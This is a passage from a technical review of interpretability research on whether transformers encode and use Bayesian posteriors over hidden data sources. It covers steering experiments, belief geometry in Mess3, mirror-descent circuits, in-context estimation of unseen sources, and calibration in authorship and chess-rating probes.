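Two fine-tuned language models show a similar difference. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models* altered the models' encoded beliefs about features that affect a recommendation. One model's recommendations partly followed the altered beliefs. The other model's recommendations matched them only 52% of the time, close to chance, which suggests that it did not use the beliefs it encoded.

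### Choosing the mixture by hand

Yan and colleagues tested use by setting the mixture coefficients themselves. At every position, they removed the part of the activation that lay in the plane of the task vectors and substituted a point of their choice:

$$h_t^{\text{new}} = \mu_t + \sum_k \alpha_k^*\,\theta_k + (I - P)(h_t - \mu_t)$$

Here $\alpha^*$ is a randomly chosen set of weights for the three sources, and $P$ projects onto the plane, so the last term leaves everything outside the plane unchanged. The network then continued its calculation from that layer.

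If the network uses its position in the triangle as a posterior, its output should become the mixture of the three sources' predictions with weights $\alpha^*$, regardless of the evidence about the source in the earlier tokens.

The predictions moved most of the way to the chosen mixture. Their average divergence from it fell from 0.11 to 0.03 nats for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. For regression, where the output is a number, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

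This could have happened merely because the plane matters, without each corner standing for a particular source. To check, Yan and colleagues repeated the Markov-chain test with other triangles in the same plane:

| Corners used for steering | Average divergence from the chosen mixture |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.233 |
| Correct task vectors | 0.062 |
| Triangle rotated by 30° | 0.075 |
| Triangle rotated by 60° | 0.112 |
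| Two sources swapped | 0.143 |
| All three sources assigned wrongly | 0.198 |

The error grew steadily as the corners moved away from the correct ones. Random vectors of the same length, which did not lie in the plane, had almost no effect (0.223).

Even the completely wrong assignment did slightly better than no steering. Without steering, the network is usually almost certain of the true source, so its prediction is far from most randomly chosen mixtures. Moving to almost any point inside the triangle makes the prediction less extreme, which reduces the average divergence. Some of the fall from 0.233 to 0.062 therefore comes from this effect rather than from reaching the right mixture. The comparison between 0.062 and the wrong assignments' 0.143 and 0.198 is fairer, and it still clearly favours the correct corners.

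The network might instead pick the most likely source and predict as if that source were certain. Replacing each chosen mixture with its most likely source gave an average divergence of 0.092, not far from 0.062, because many random mixtures have a dominant source. But near the middle of the triangle, where the sources have similar weights, the pick-one rule failed badly while steering with the full mixture remained accurate. This is good evidence that the later layers treat the position in the triangle as a set of graded weights.

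Yan and colleagues also tested whether the network needs the plane. They subtracted a multiple of the activation's component in it and measured how much of the benefit of context disappeared, where the benefit is the reduction in loss that earlier tokens had brought. In the middle layers, the damage on sequences from the three main training sources was 84% of the benefit for regression, 132% for Markov chains and 211% for dice. A figure above 100% means that the predictions became worse than they would have been with no context. (These networks had also trained on rarer sources, and the damage was far smaller on sources they had never seen.)

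The steering left about a quarter of the original divergence, both for dice and for Markov chains. One reason may be that the rest of the activation, which the intervention didn't change, contains further evidence about the true source. Emneby and colleagues also cite a warning by Makelov and others (2024) that an intervention can push activations to values that never occur naturally and so activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use. This is less of a worry here because evenly balanced weights occur naturally early in a sequence. But they rarely occur after 150 tokens from one source, so some of the altered activations were combinations that had seldom occurred in training.

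Steering by mixing corners also suits these experiments unusually well, because every posterior over three sources lies in a flat triangle. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examined a pretrained language model that read numbers drawn from an unknown distribution, and found that its representations of different beliefs lay on a curved surface. Moving activations in a straight line changed other aspects of the belief along with the intended one, while interventions that followed the curve avoided this. If steering a large model in a straight line causes unintended changes, the path between the two beliefs may therefore be wrong, even if the model uses the representation.

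## How transformer layers approximate the posterior

The exact update works through a sequence one token at a time, because each new belief depends on the one before it. A transformer layer processes all positions at once. At position $d$, an attention head adds

$$\sum_{s \le d} A_{d,s}\, v_s$$

to the residual stream. Here $v_s$ is a linear function of the vector at position $s$, and the attention weights $A_{d,s}$ are nonnegative and add up to one. In the first layer, the vector at position $s$ holds only the token there and its position, so $v_s$ can't depend on what an observer believed before that token arrived. After attention, a feed-forward step (a small MLP) transforms the vector at each position without access to the others.

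In principle, several layers can do the exact calculation, because the matrices in a product can be grouped in any way. With eight tokens, the first layer could multiply neighbouring pairs of matrices, the second could multiply those results in pairs, and the third could finish the product. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses such a tree of products, whose depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (Hu, Liu and Jin, 2024) proves that $L$ layers can fit any HMM on sequences of at least $2^L$ tokens. In its experiments, a fixed depth was enough for randomly generated HMMs, but the depth needed for more structured ones grew roughly with the logarithm of the length.

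A real transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long the text is. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) proves that such a network cannot approximate the posterior well for some HMMs unless its size grows faster than any polynomial. For easier processes, we can ask what a shallow network computes instead of the exact posterior.

### Adding up evidence in Mess3

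Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, answered this for transformers with a single layer. They trained them on many versions of Mess3, which differ in $x$, the probability of moving to each of the other two states, and $\alpha$, the probability of emitting the token that matches the new state. (The version described earlier has $x = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$.)

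For tokens $z_1, \dots, z_d$, the exact rule multiplies the starting belief $\pi$, with one-third on each state, by one matrix per token and rescales the result. Attention can't carry out this chain of multiplications in one layer, but it can add up separate contributions. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore wrote down a constrained belief, in which every token makes its own correction to $\pi$:

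$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[\, P(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi \,\big]$$

$S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$. Each bracket is the change that token $z_s$ would make to the belief about the current state if it were the only token observed.

In Mess3, old evidence fades at a constant rate. Each step multiplies a belief's distance from $\pi$ by $\zeta = 1 - 3x$, so the formula becomes

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \zeta^{\,d-s}\, u_{z_s}$$

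where $u_z$ is the correction for a token $z$ that has only just appeared. This has the form of an attention head's output, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\zeta$ for every step back.

For $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the factor is 0.55, and a fresh A raises the probability of state A by 0.267. The two beliefs compare as follows:

| Tokens so far | Exact probability of state A | Constrained value |
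|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A, B | 0.316 | 0.347 |
| A, A | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| A, A, A | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| ten As | 0.818 | 0.924 |

The constrained belief is exact for one token and close for two, but it overshoots when the tokens agree. This is because the sum adds the same amount for every A, while under the exact rule another A has less effect once state A is already likely.

The overshoot is severe when tokens are more informative. For $x = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, two As give state A a "probability" of 1.29. A network could still hold this value, since activations don't have to be valid probabilities. But Piotrowski and colleagues found that the formula matched their networks best for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually worse outside that range.

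### The fractal after attention

The constrained formula also predicts a shape. Each new token shrinks the previous distance from $\pi$ by $\zeta$ and adds a fixed shift towards one corner:

$$r_d - \pi = \zeta\,(r_{d-1} - \pi) + u_{z_d}$$

The long-run pattern therefore consists of three undistorted copies of itself, each scaled by $\zeta$. When $x = 1/6$, this factor is one half and the pattern is a Sierpinski triangle. The exact beliefs form distorted copies because the exact update divides by a total that depends on the current belief.

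Piotrowski and colleagues found both patterns in the same networks. The activations formed a fractal close to the constrained one after attention, and then the fractal of exact beliefs after the feed-forward step. Someone who examined only the activations after attention would have found a clear geometric structure that was not the correct posterior.

Most of the theory's more detailed predictions held. For $x = 0.15$, attention fell by a factor of about 0.55 per step back, almost regardless of which tokens were present. The vectors $v_s$ formed three clusters at the corners of a triangle, one for each token. Positions that received more attention had shorter vectors, which keeps each token's total contribution correct, and this was most visible at the first position. However, the token embeddings at the first two positions pointed opposite to the predicted direction, and the researchers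 don't know why.

Processes that rarely stay in the same state provide a stronger test. If $x$ is above 1/3, $\zeta$ is negative, so each token's contribution should change sign at every step. At $x = 0.5$, for example, the process always leaves its current state, so an A that was evidence for state A becomes evidence against it one step later. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this alternation, but two heads can if their vectors point in opposite directions and one handles even distances while the other handles odd ones. Trained networks with one head made worse predictions and had an incomplete belief geometry, while those with two heads learned the predicted solution. This is good evidence for the account, because it correctly predicted that networks with only one head would fail here.

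### What the feed-forward step can correct

In the table above, the feed-forward step has to turn 0.924 into roughly 0.818 and leave 0.600 unchanged. Piotrowski and colleagues describe this step as a smooth warping that stretches some regions and compresses others, but they have no formula for it.

The feed-forward correction can use only the information that attention has gathered. When $x \approx 0.127$, $\zeta \approx 0.618$ and $\zeta + \zeta^2 = 1$, so the contexts (A, A, B) and (B, B, A) have exactly the same constrained belief, with states A and B equally likely. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the exact probabilities of states A and B are 0.42 and 0.44 after the first context, and 0.44 and 0.42 after the second. A feed-forward step that received only the sum could not distinguish the two contexts. It could do so only if the residual stream also kept other information, such as the latest token,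 in another direction. The loss is small here, which helps explain how such an approximation can predict so well.

The wind-tunnel experiments suggest a similar division of labour in deeper networks. Agarwal and colleagues fitted probes to predict the entropy of the correct posterior and compared their accuracy before and after each part of a layer. Accuracy improved most after the feed-forward steps. They interpret this to mean that attention moves information to where it is needed and feed-forward steps do most of the numerical computation.

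Their nine-layer HMM transformer was also far more accurate than a single layer's sum could be, at least at its training length of 20 symbols. A variant trained without attention in the top two layers still had an entropy error of only 0.0016 bits at that length. On sequences of 50 symbols, its error rose to 1.79 bits, compared with 0.029 bits for the full network.

### Evidence about the source doesn't fade

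A Mess3 token soon becomes irrelevant to the current state, but in a mixture every token remains evidence about the source, so the constrained formula would keep adding corrections that never shrink. In a mixture of the 0.8 coin and the fair coin, one flip that lands heads raises the weight on the 0.8 coin from 0.5 to 0.615. Under the formula, ten such flips would raise it to 1.65, which is not a valid probability.

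Adding works much better with logarithms. For coins, as in the earlier example, the log-odds are a sum over flips. For Markov chains, they are a sum over pairs of neighbouring tokens. A transformer could therefore use one layer to bring each token together with the one before it, use a second to average the evidence over the context, and then turn the result into source weights. (Since attention averages, the last step also needs to know how many tokens there were.)

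In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found a circuit of this general form. They trained two-layer transformers on mixtures of ten-state Markov chains, then replaced the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. In networks that had learned to identify the active chain, the first attention layer attended mainly to the previous token. The second attended broadly over the sequence and built a summary of the chain, which later computation used to choose the right transition probabilities. The circuit needed both attention layers and both feed-forward steps.

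### Learning mixture weights by mirror descent

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) presents a complete algorithm for a related problem. Its generator has a fixed table $P$ of transition probabilities between five tokens. For each sequence, it draws hidden weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$ that sum to one, with $m$ between 3 and 5. To produce a token, it picks one of the last $m$ positions, using the weights as probabilities, and draws the next token from the row of $P$ for the token at that position.

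The hidden quantity that stays fixed for a sequence is a set of proportions, and the generator makes a new choice at every step. More text makes an observer more certain of the proportions, but doesn't push them towards 0 or 1 the way it pushes the weights on sources. The exact prediction uses the posterior average of each $\lambda_g$. This average is impractical to calculate directly, so D'Angelo and Flammarion estimated it by random sampling.

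Mirror descent is an optimisation method that, in the form used here, suits quantities that must stay positive and add up to one. It multiplies each weight by the exponential of its gradient and rescales the results:

$$\lambda_g^{\text{new}} = \frac{\lambda_g \exp(\eta\, \partial \ell / \partial \lambda_g)}{\sum_h \lambda_h \exp(\eta\, \partial \ell / \partial \lambda_h)}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the sequence and $\eta$ is the step size. One step from equal weights needs only the "responsibility" of each earlier position for each token:

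$$\gamma_k(g) = \frac{P(y_{k-g},\, y_k)}{\sum_h P(y_{k-h},\, y_k)}$$

Suppose there are two candidate positions. If the token at the first would produce the current token with probability 0.6, and the token at the second would produce it with probability 0.2, the positions' responsibilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

D'Angelo and Flammarion constructed a transformer that carries out this step in three layers:

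1. The first layer's attention scores are the logarithms of the entries in $P$. Attention exponentiates its scores and rescales them to add up to one, so the attention weights are exactly the responsibilities.
2. The second layer averages the responsibilities over the sequence.
3. The third layer multiplies the averages by a constant $\beta$ and uses them as its own attention scores. The resulting attention weights on the last $m$ tokens are the estimates of $\lambda$, and the output matrix applies $P$.

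They also proved that, when there is little evidence, one step agrees with the Bayesian average to first order. One step becomes inaccurate on long sequences because the average responsibilities converge, and exponentiating them with a fixed $\beta$ doesn't generally give the true weights, even with more text.

Trained three-layer transformers were about as accurate as the construction at every length tested. Both were close to the Bayesian prediction on short sequences and clearly worse on long ones. The trained transformers' attention patterns also resembled the constructed ones, and their first layer had learned a close copy of $P$. The similarities in both errors and internal structure are strong evidence that these transformers learned something very like one step of mirror descent.

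The case is weaker for deeper networks. Five-layer transformers predicted about as well as two steps of mirror descent, but D'Angelo and Flammarion present this only as a comparison of performance. Adding ever more steps would not bring a network to the Bayesian answer either, because mirror descent run to convergence finds the weights that best fit the sequence, and these predict worse than the posterior average. Mirror descent came closer to the Bayesian answer when it was stopped early.

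The setup was also unusual. The main networks had no feed-forward layers, and the researchers trained them to minimize squared error at the last token only, partly so that a single value of $\beta$ would be right. A language model trained at every position would need a different $\beta$ for each context length or a single compromise value.

### Early and late layers with 8,192 sources

*Transformers as Multi-task Learners* looked for a similar order of operations in a larger network, with 16 layers, 16 heads per layer and 1,024-dimensional activations. The researchers trained it on about 131,000 sequences from the 8,192 HMMs described earlier, an average of 16 per HMM.

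The researchers tested how well each layer's activations identified earlier tokens, the current hidden state and the active source. Accuracy for earlier tokens rose and then fell across the layers, peaking in later layers for more distant tokens. The network seems to collect nearby tokens first, then more distant ones, and eventually discard the individual tokens. The hidden state became identifiable in earlier layers than the source did. In a separate test, they shuffled the positions of the examples in the context. Attention in layers 9 to 15 depended less on position than attention in lower layers.

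This order makes sense if recent tokens are enough to estimate the state while the source requires evidence from the whole context. But the researchers compared the two within a single source, so a classifier for the hidden state didn't have to infer the source, which made its task easier. They also measured how often the network and the classifiers were right, but didn't compare either with the exact posterior. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about where information appears than about how accurately the network weights it.

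### An error that stops falling

If layers compute an approximation of the posterior, longer training should improve it only up to a point. The 100-million-step Mess3 run in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* is consistent with this, since its probe error fell at first but eventually rose and began to level off.

Piotrowski and colleagues show a transformer building its belief from an approximate sum and a learned correction, which supports the paper's explanation that the network settles near the exact beliefs but not on them. The paper's author, Farrugia-Roberts, devised the simple model behind that explanation at about 50 million steps, after the error had started to rise, and correctly predicted from it that the error would level off. However, this was a single run.

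The probe's error could also rise late in training even if the network's inference were as good as before. The probe is linear, but the log-probabilities that the last layer must produce are not a linear function of the belief, so the activations might move towards a form that is better for prediction and worse for a linear probe. Repeating the long run with several networks, and fitting nonlinear probes alongside the linear ones, would help to separate the two explanations.

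A tiny measured excess loss also can't establish that a network has reached the exact posterior. On the fixed batch of 1,024 test sequences, the excess loss sometimes fell slightly below zero. No predictor can beat the exact one on average over the process, but one can by chance on a particular set of sequences.

### What to expect from a probe

In the one-layer Mess3 networks, the right place to look for a posterior was in the activations after the feed-forward step. For the posterior over sources, it may be in the middle layers of a deeper network, as it was for Yan and colleagues' Markov chains.

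It also helps to compare the activations with plausible approximations as well as the exact posterior. The constrained and exact beliefs for Mess3 differ most after long runs of the same token, so those contexts best distinguish them. If a probe's errors follow the pattern an approximation predicts, they are evidence about the algorithm, and there is no reason to expect more training to remove them.

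## Unseen sources and long-range structure

Interpreting activations as a posterior over sources can fail in two ways, even when the experimenter knows every rule of the training data. The context may come from a source absent from training, so none of the candidate sources is correct. Or the source may be familiar, but its next token may depend on events far back in the sequence, so the source and the last few tokens don't fully summarise the context.

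### Choosing a source or estimating one

Suppose the training data come from three equally common dice. Die A rolls a six half the time and every other face with probability 0.1, die B does the same with ones, and die C is fair. A predictor can choose among the known dice by weighting their predictions by the posterior, as in earlier sections. It can also ignore the known dice and estimate the biases from the rolls alone. If it considers all possible biases equally likely at the start, then after $t$ rolls it gives a face that has come up $n$ times the probability

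$$\frac{n+1}{t+6}$$

| Rolls so far | Next roll | True probability | Choosing | Estimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rolls of die A: 5 sixes, 1 of each other face | six | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 10 rolls of a new die: 5 threes, 1 of each other face | three | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| 60 rolls of the new die: 30 threes, 6 of each other face | three | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Choosing among the known dice works faster when the die is familiar, because it only requires telling three dice apart. On the new die, its predictions never become accurate. None of the known dice rolls a three more than one time in six, so no weighting of them can give threes a higher probability. After 60 rolls of the new die, the posterior favours the fair die by hundreds of millions to one, so a confident posterior is not evidence that the true source is among the options.

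Both predictors follow Bayes' rule and differ only in their priors. A prior can also allow for both cases, for example by giving the three dice a total of 99% and all other dice the remaining 1%. Ten rolls of the new die then raise the probability of "some other die" to about 2%, and sixty rolls raise it to 99.9%. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) derives a similar transition for regression problems that come in clusters. The posterior mostly shifts weight between clusters when there are few examples, then moves towards the particular problem in the prompt when there are many. Predictions can get worse before they improve, because a few examples may favour the wrong cluster.

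For Markov chains, estimating means counting how often one token has followed another. For linear regression, it means using ridge regression to fit the hidden weights to the examples in the context.

### How the number of training sources matters

Choosing among a finite set of training sources gives the lowest training loss, but networks trained on many sources don't do this. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained eight-layer transformers on regression problems with eight hidden weights. With up to about 64 sources, the transformers matched the choosing predictor and did badly on new sources. With more, their predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression, and they did better on new sources than the choosing predictor.

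Training on more sequences brought the network closer to choosing when the number of sources was below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$, but closer to ridge regression when it was above. The move towards ridge regression occurred even though the extra sequences came from the same finite set and choosing would have had a lower loss. In a smaller four-layer network, the threshold was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$. The threshold was higher for problems with more hidden weights and lower with stronger weight decay, which penalises large parameters.

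Raventós and colleagues called the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it ignores the actual training prior. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) instead describe it as Bayesian inference with a broader prior, and ask why a network would adopt one prior or the other. They studied regression, classification and a task equivalent to rolling dice. When the number of sources was intermediate, networks first behaved like the estimating predictor and later like the choosing one.

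Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Choosing among the sources predicts the training data better but requires the network to store every source. The simpler strategy dominates early in training, until enough evidence accumulates for the more accurate one to outweigh its extra complexity. Adding sources makes choosing more complex and delays the switch, and the delay grows faster than the number of sources. A formula based on this trade-off, with three fitted parameters, closely predicted the networks' outputs throughout training, including under conditions they had not used to fit it.

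A network trained on Markov chains can use at least four strategies. It can track the frequencies of single tokens or of pairs, and it can use either to choose among the training chains or to estimate the current chain from the context. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* identifies all four in trained networks. Which one dominates depends on the number of training chains, the amount of training and the length of the context. The paper models a network's output at any moment as a weighted average of the four strategies' predictions, so a network that matches neither exact predictor may be partway between them.

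It is unclear whether networks above the threshold would ever switch back to choosing. Raventós and colleagues trained their small networks for four times as long, up to two million steps, and the threshold did not move. But if the time to switch grows as fast as Wurgaft and colleagues found, a run that stops too early looks the same as one that would never switch.

### Three common sources and many rare ones

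The networks described so far either mostly chose or mostly estimated. To see whether one network can do both, Yan and colleagues trained networks on sequences drawn 90% from three main sources and 10% from $2^m$ rare ones. They then tested the networks on the main sources and on new ones.

For each network they compared two divergences, one between its predictions and those of the choosing predictor, and one between its predictions and those of the estimating predictor. The logarithm of their ratio is negative if the network is closer to choosing and positive if it is closer to estimating. These are the results for Markov chains:

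| Number of rare sources | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare sources share 10% of the data | −4.15 | −2.99 | −1.45 | 0.90 | 2.99 |
| Each rare source has a fixed amount of data | −1.28 | −1.63 | −1.45 | −0.56 | not possible |

In the first row, the networks switch to estimating at about 150 rare sources. But adding rare sources also leaves less data for each. Over 30,000 steps with 128 sequences each, training includes about 6,000 sequences from each rare source when there are 64 of them, but only 375 when there are 1,024.

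In the second row, each rare source has as much data as it had when there were 64, which removes this difference. The networks then kept choosing at every number of rare sources tested with that amount. With 1,024 rare sources, this would have required more data than the whole training set, so Yan and colleagues gave the rare sources 80% of the sequences, half the intended amount for each. That network switched to estimating.

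Making the network wider delayed the switch but never prevented it. The switch came at about 32 rare sources with a width of 32 and at about 390 with a width of 512. Yan and colleagues conclude that the decrease in data per source causes the switch and that model size affects its timing. The evidence for this is good up to 256 rare sources, although by then the value in the second row had begun to rise towards zero.

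### Where the network represents a new source

The task vectors of the three main sources span only a plane, which has too few dimensions for estimating the biases of a six-sided die, since these can vary in five. Yan and colleagues prove a more general result for networks in which small changes in activation cause only small changes in prediction. If the possible sources vary in many more dimensions than the plane has, such a network must move some activations away from the plane to predict all the sources well. The theorem doesn't establish the direction in which they must move.

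In networks trained with many rare sources, activations for new sources became nearly perpendicular to the plane. The share of their variance inside the plane fell from high to near zero during training. In networks trained with few or no rare sources, that share stayed high, and the activations lay in or near the triangle formed by the task vectors.

A low share of variance in the plane is therefore a sign of an unfamiliar source only in a network that has learned to estimate. In a network that only chooses among known sources, a new source can look like an ambiguous sequence from those sources, and the share can't be used to detect it.

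A low share could also arise by chance, because two random planes in 128 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with an average overlap of 1.6%. Yan and colleagues therefore searched for the directions that mattered most for predicting new sources, without restricting where they could lie. Early in training, these directions overlapped the plane by 8% to 14%. By the end, the overlap was no greater than chance in all but the first two layers, so the separation was a result of training.

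In the Markov-chain network, the transition frequencies of a new source still partly predicted its position in the plane, with an $R^2$ of 0.49, compared with 0.05 for random directions outside the plane. Yan and colleagues suggest that this position represents which of the main sources the new one resembles. A probe restricted to the plane would therefore give meaningful information about a new source, but it would miss most of what the network uses to predict that source.

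### Damaging one ability and sparing the other

If the network uses separate directions for familiar and new sources, it should be possible to damage its predictions for either kind alone. Yan and colleagues tried this with two interventions. One was the subtraction described earlier, which targets the part of the activation in the plane. The other subtracted the part along a few directions perpendicular to the plane. They had selected these directions because subtracting them damaged predictions for the rare sources, without using any data from the main sources.

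The table gives the percentage of the benefit of context that each intervention removed, averaged over the middle layers:

| | Plane: main sources | Plane: new sources | Other directions: main sources | Other directions: new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Markov chains | 132 | 13 | 2 | 100 |
| Regression | 84 | −1 | 3 | 85 |

Subtracting the same number of random directions removed only 2% to 3% of the benefit for new sources. Repeating the dice and Markov-chain experiments with new random seeds changed the size of the effects but not the pattern.

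The interventions subtracted 1.5 to 2.5 times the component, which reverses its sign rather than just deleting it. The table is therefore good evidence that the two abilities depend on different directions, but the damage it shows is greater than a simple deletion would cause. In a separate test, Yan and colleagues deleted just one direction from the Markov-chain network, and the loss on new sources rose by at most 0.03 nats.

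The separation also fails in the last layers, where the next-token prediction dominates the activation and intervening on either set of directions damages both abilities.

The perpendicular directions mostly fit the idea that the networks estimate new sources from counts. In the last layer of the dice network, the observed frequencies of the faces explained about 88% of the variance along these directions. In the last layer of the Markov-chain network, the frequencies of the tokens that had followed the current one explained about 75%. But in that network's first three layers, such simple statistics explained at most 4%, even though subtracting the directions there still damaged predictions, and it is unknown what those layers represent.

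### Sources with a longer memory

The task-vector description assumes that the source and the current token determine the activation in a long context. This assumption suits the Markov chains above, but in a chain of order $w$, the next token depends on the last $w$ tokens. Yan and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of such chains, up to order 10.

At order 10, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the source and the current token left 90% of the activation variance unexplained. Fixing the last ten tokens instead of one reduced the unexplained share to 8%. The first result alone could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the network had no stable representation of the source.

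For chains of order 5 with a vocabulary of eight tokens, the share fell from 77% to 2%, but this is weaker evidence. There are 32,768 possible runs of five tokens, and if only a few sequences share each run, their average will fit them closely whatever the network does. This is less likely to be a problem for runs of ten tokens from a vocabulary of two, because only 1,024 are possible.

The description fit less well at orders 3 and 5 with two tokens, where 17% to 18% of the variance remained unexplained and the effects of the source and the recent tokens were not additive. With eight tokens, however, the mixing coefficients matched the exact posterior about as well at orders 2 and 3 as at order 1. A longer memory therefore doesn't rule out task vectors, provided the analysis takes enough recent tokens into account.

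Networks also switched to estimating at a smaller number of rare sources when the chains had longer memory. With a two-token vocabulary, the switch came at roughly 830 rare sources for order-1 chains and at six for order-10 chains. This fits the argument about dimensions, since an order-10 chain has 1,024 probabilities to estimate, compared with two for an order-1 chain.

### Histories without a short summary

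For some sources, no fixed number of recent tokens is enough. Yan and colleagues built an example from balanced bracket strings, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. Each source is one of the 16,796 such strings with 20 brackets. To generate a sequence, the program writes 192 random digits, then goes through them from left to right, replacing about one in four with the next bracket from the string until no brackets are left. A short string such as (()) might produce 4 ( 0 2 5 ( 1 ) ).

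The best prediction of the next bracket depends on which training strings are still possible, and therefore on every bracket so far. The number of unmatched opening brackets seems a natural summary, but it loses information. The histories (()) and() both have none, yet they are compatible with different strings. (If all 16,796 strings were equally common, this number and the number of brackets so far would be enough for the best prediction. With a smaller set of strings they generally aren't.)

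The trained network kept the whole bracket history. In an analysis of 64 strings, fixing the number of unmatched brackets left 58% to 84% of the activation variance unexplained, depending on the layer, while fixing the full history left only 2% to 4%. A probe that reduced the last layer's activations to two dimensions distinguished the 35 possible histories of seven brackets with 98.6% accuracy. The number of unmatched brackets sorts those histories into only four groups.

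Yan and colleagues also fixed the source and the last three brackets, and report that the unexplained share rose to nearly 100% at positions where a bracket had to match one far back. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 2% to 4%, because they calculated it separately for each bracket position, and the source and position together determine the whole history. The comparison between the full history and the number of unmatched brackets is therefore better evidence.

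They conclude that task vectors do not exist for this language. One can still average the activations for each string, but the average does not represent a stable state, because the activation changes with each new bracket while the string lasts. The string ends after about 80 tokens on average, and only random digits follow, so the network no longer has to infer the source.

The network may still have inferred the source. The bracket history determines exactly which training strings are still possible, so a network that keeps the history has all the information in the posterior. It doesn't store that information as a weighted average of source vectors plus a contribution from recent tokens, so a researcher who looked only for task vectors could miss a correct inference.

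## Models trained on people or agents whose identity is recorded

Many datasets record who played a chess game or wrote a novel, even though nobody can write down the rules by which the player picked moves or the novelist picked words. A researcher can hide the identity labels from a network, train it on the moves or text alone, and then test whether a probe recovers the source. However, the likelihood of the moves or text for each person is unknown, so nobody can calculate the correct posterior.

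One can estimate likelihoods by training a separate model for each person. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one GPT-2 network from scratch on the writing of each of eight authors. Each network predicted its own author's unseen text better than it predicted the other authors' text.

Estimates that rank authors correctly can still give the wrong probabilities. LambdaG, a method for checking whether two texts share an author, compares how probable a text is under a model of one author's grammar and under models of other people's. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) describes the result as an uncalibrated log-likelihood ratio, which needs adjusting using labelled cases. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) notes that such scores can overstate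 the evidence when texts are long or repetitive.

Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a method based on Llama 3 70B picked the right author from ten candidates about 85% of the time. That figure would be the same whether the method gave each author it chose a probability of 0.85 or 0.99.

### Checking a stated probability

Labels can show whether a posterior's probabilities are accurate across many passages, but not whether the probability for a single passage is right. A posterior is calibrated if speaker A produced about 80% of the passages for which it gives A a probability of 0.8. *Same or Different?* (2023) uses this definition for authorship.

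Suppose two speakers are equally common, and a model produces these results on labelled passages:

| Stated probability of speaker A | Passages | Expected from A | Actually from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 120 | 100 |
| 0.94 | 170 | 160 | 136 |

In the second row, chance would typically move the count by about 5, so a shortfall of 20 is good evidence of overconfidence. The stated odds in the three rows are 1, 4 and 16 to 1, which are the squares of the actual odds of 1, 2 and 4 to 1, so the model behaves as if it counted every clue twice. This could happen if it treated a speaker's repeated phrase as new evidence each time.

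Halving the log-odds would correct it. Logistic regression, the usual calibration method in forensic work, finds such a correction by fitting a slope and an offset to labelled cases. Halving the log-odds would not change the model's accuracy, because the same speaker would remain more likely in every passage.

A calibrated posterior can still be far from the exact one. In the earlier example of the 0.8 coin and the fair coin, a predictor that uses only the last of 24 flips gives the 0.8 coin a probability of 0.62 after heads. This is calibrated, since 62% of sequences that end in heads come from that coin, but the exact posterior given all 24 flips is often above 0.99.

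Barlow and colleagues therefore use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, a score that also penalises weak evidence. A system that provides no information scores 1, and lower is better. The last-flip predictor would score 0.93. But for real speakers the lowest achievable score is unknown, so the score can rank two models but can't measure how far either is from the optimum.

The test passages also need the same proportions of speakers as the training data. If A and B were equally common in training, a correct posterior of 0.8 for A means that the text is four times as likely under A as under B. In a test set with nine passages from B for each one from A, only 31% of passages with this posterior would come from A, and a correct model would look badly overconfident.

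Fitting a probe to speaker labels by logistic regression tends to make its probabilities calibrated, whatever the network does with the information. A better test of the network would use speaker weights not fitted to the labels, such as those implied by its next-token predictions. Calculating these requires a good model of each speaker.

### Chess players and their skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers with 25 million and 50 million parameters on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The networks received the moves one character at a time but never the players' Elo ratings, which are higher for stronger players. Karvonen used these ratings to fit probes.

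The first probe estimated White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most ratings were between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor probe was rarely far off. Karvonen then tried an easier task, telling players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 69.3% on an untrained network of the same design.

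This is good evidence that training created information about skill. But the best possible accuracy is unknown, and a probe for the rating does not recover a distribution over ratings. An estimate of 1700 could mean that the network puts most of its probability near 1700, or that it splits it between 1400 and 2000. These distributions should lead to different predictions, since the second gives more weight to both blunders and excellent moves.

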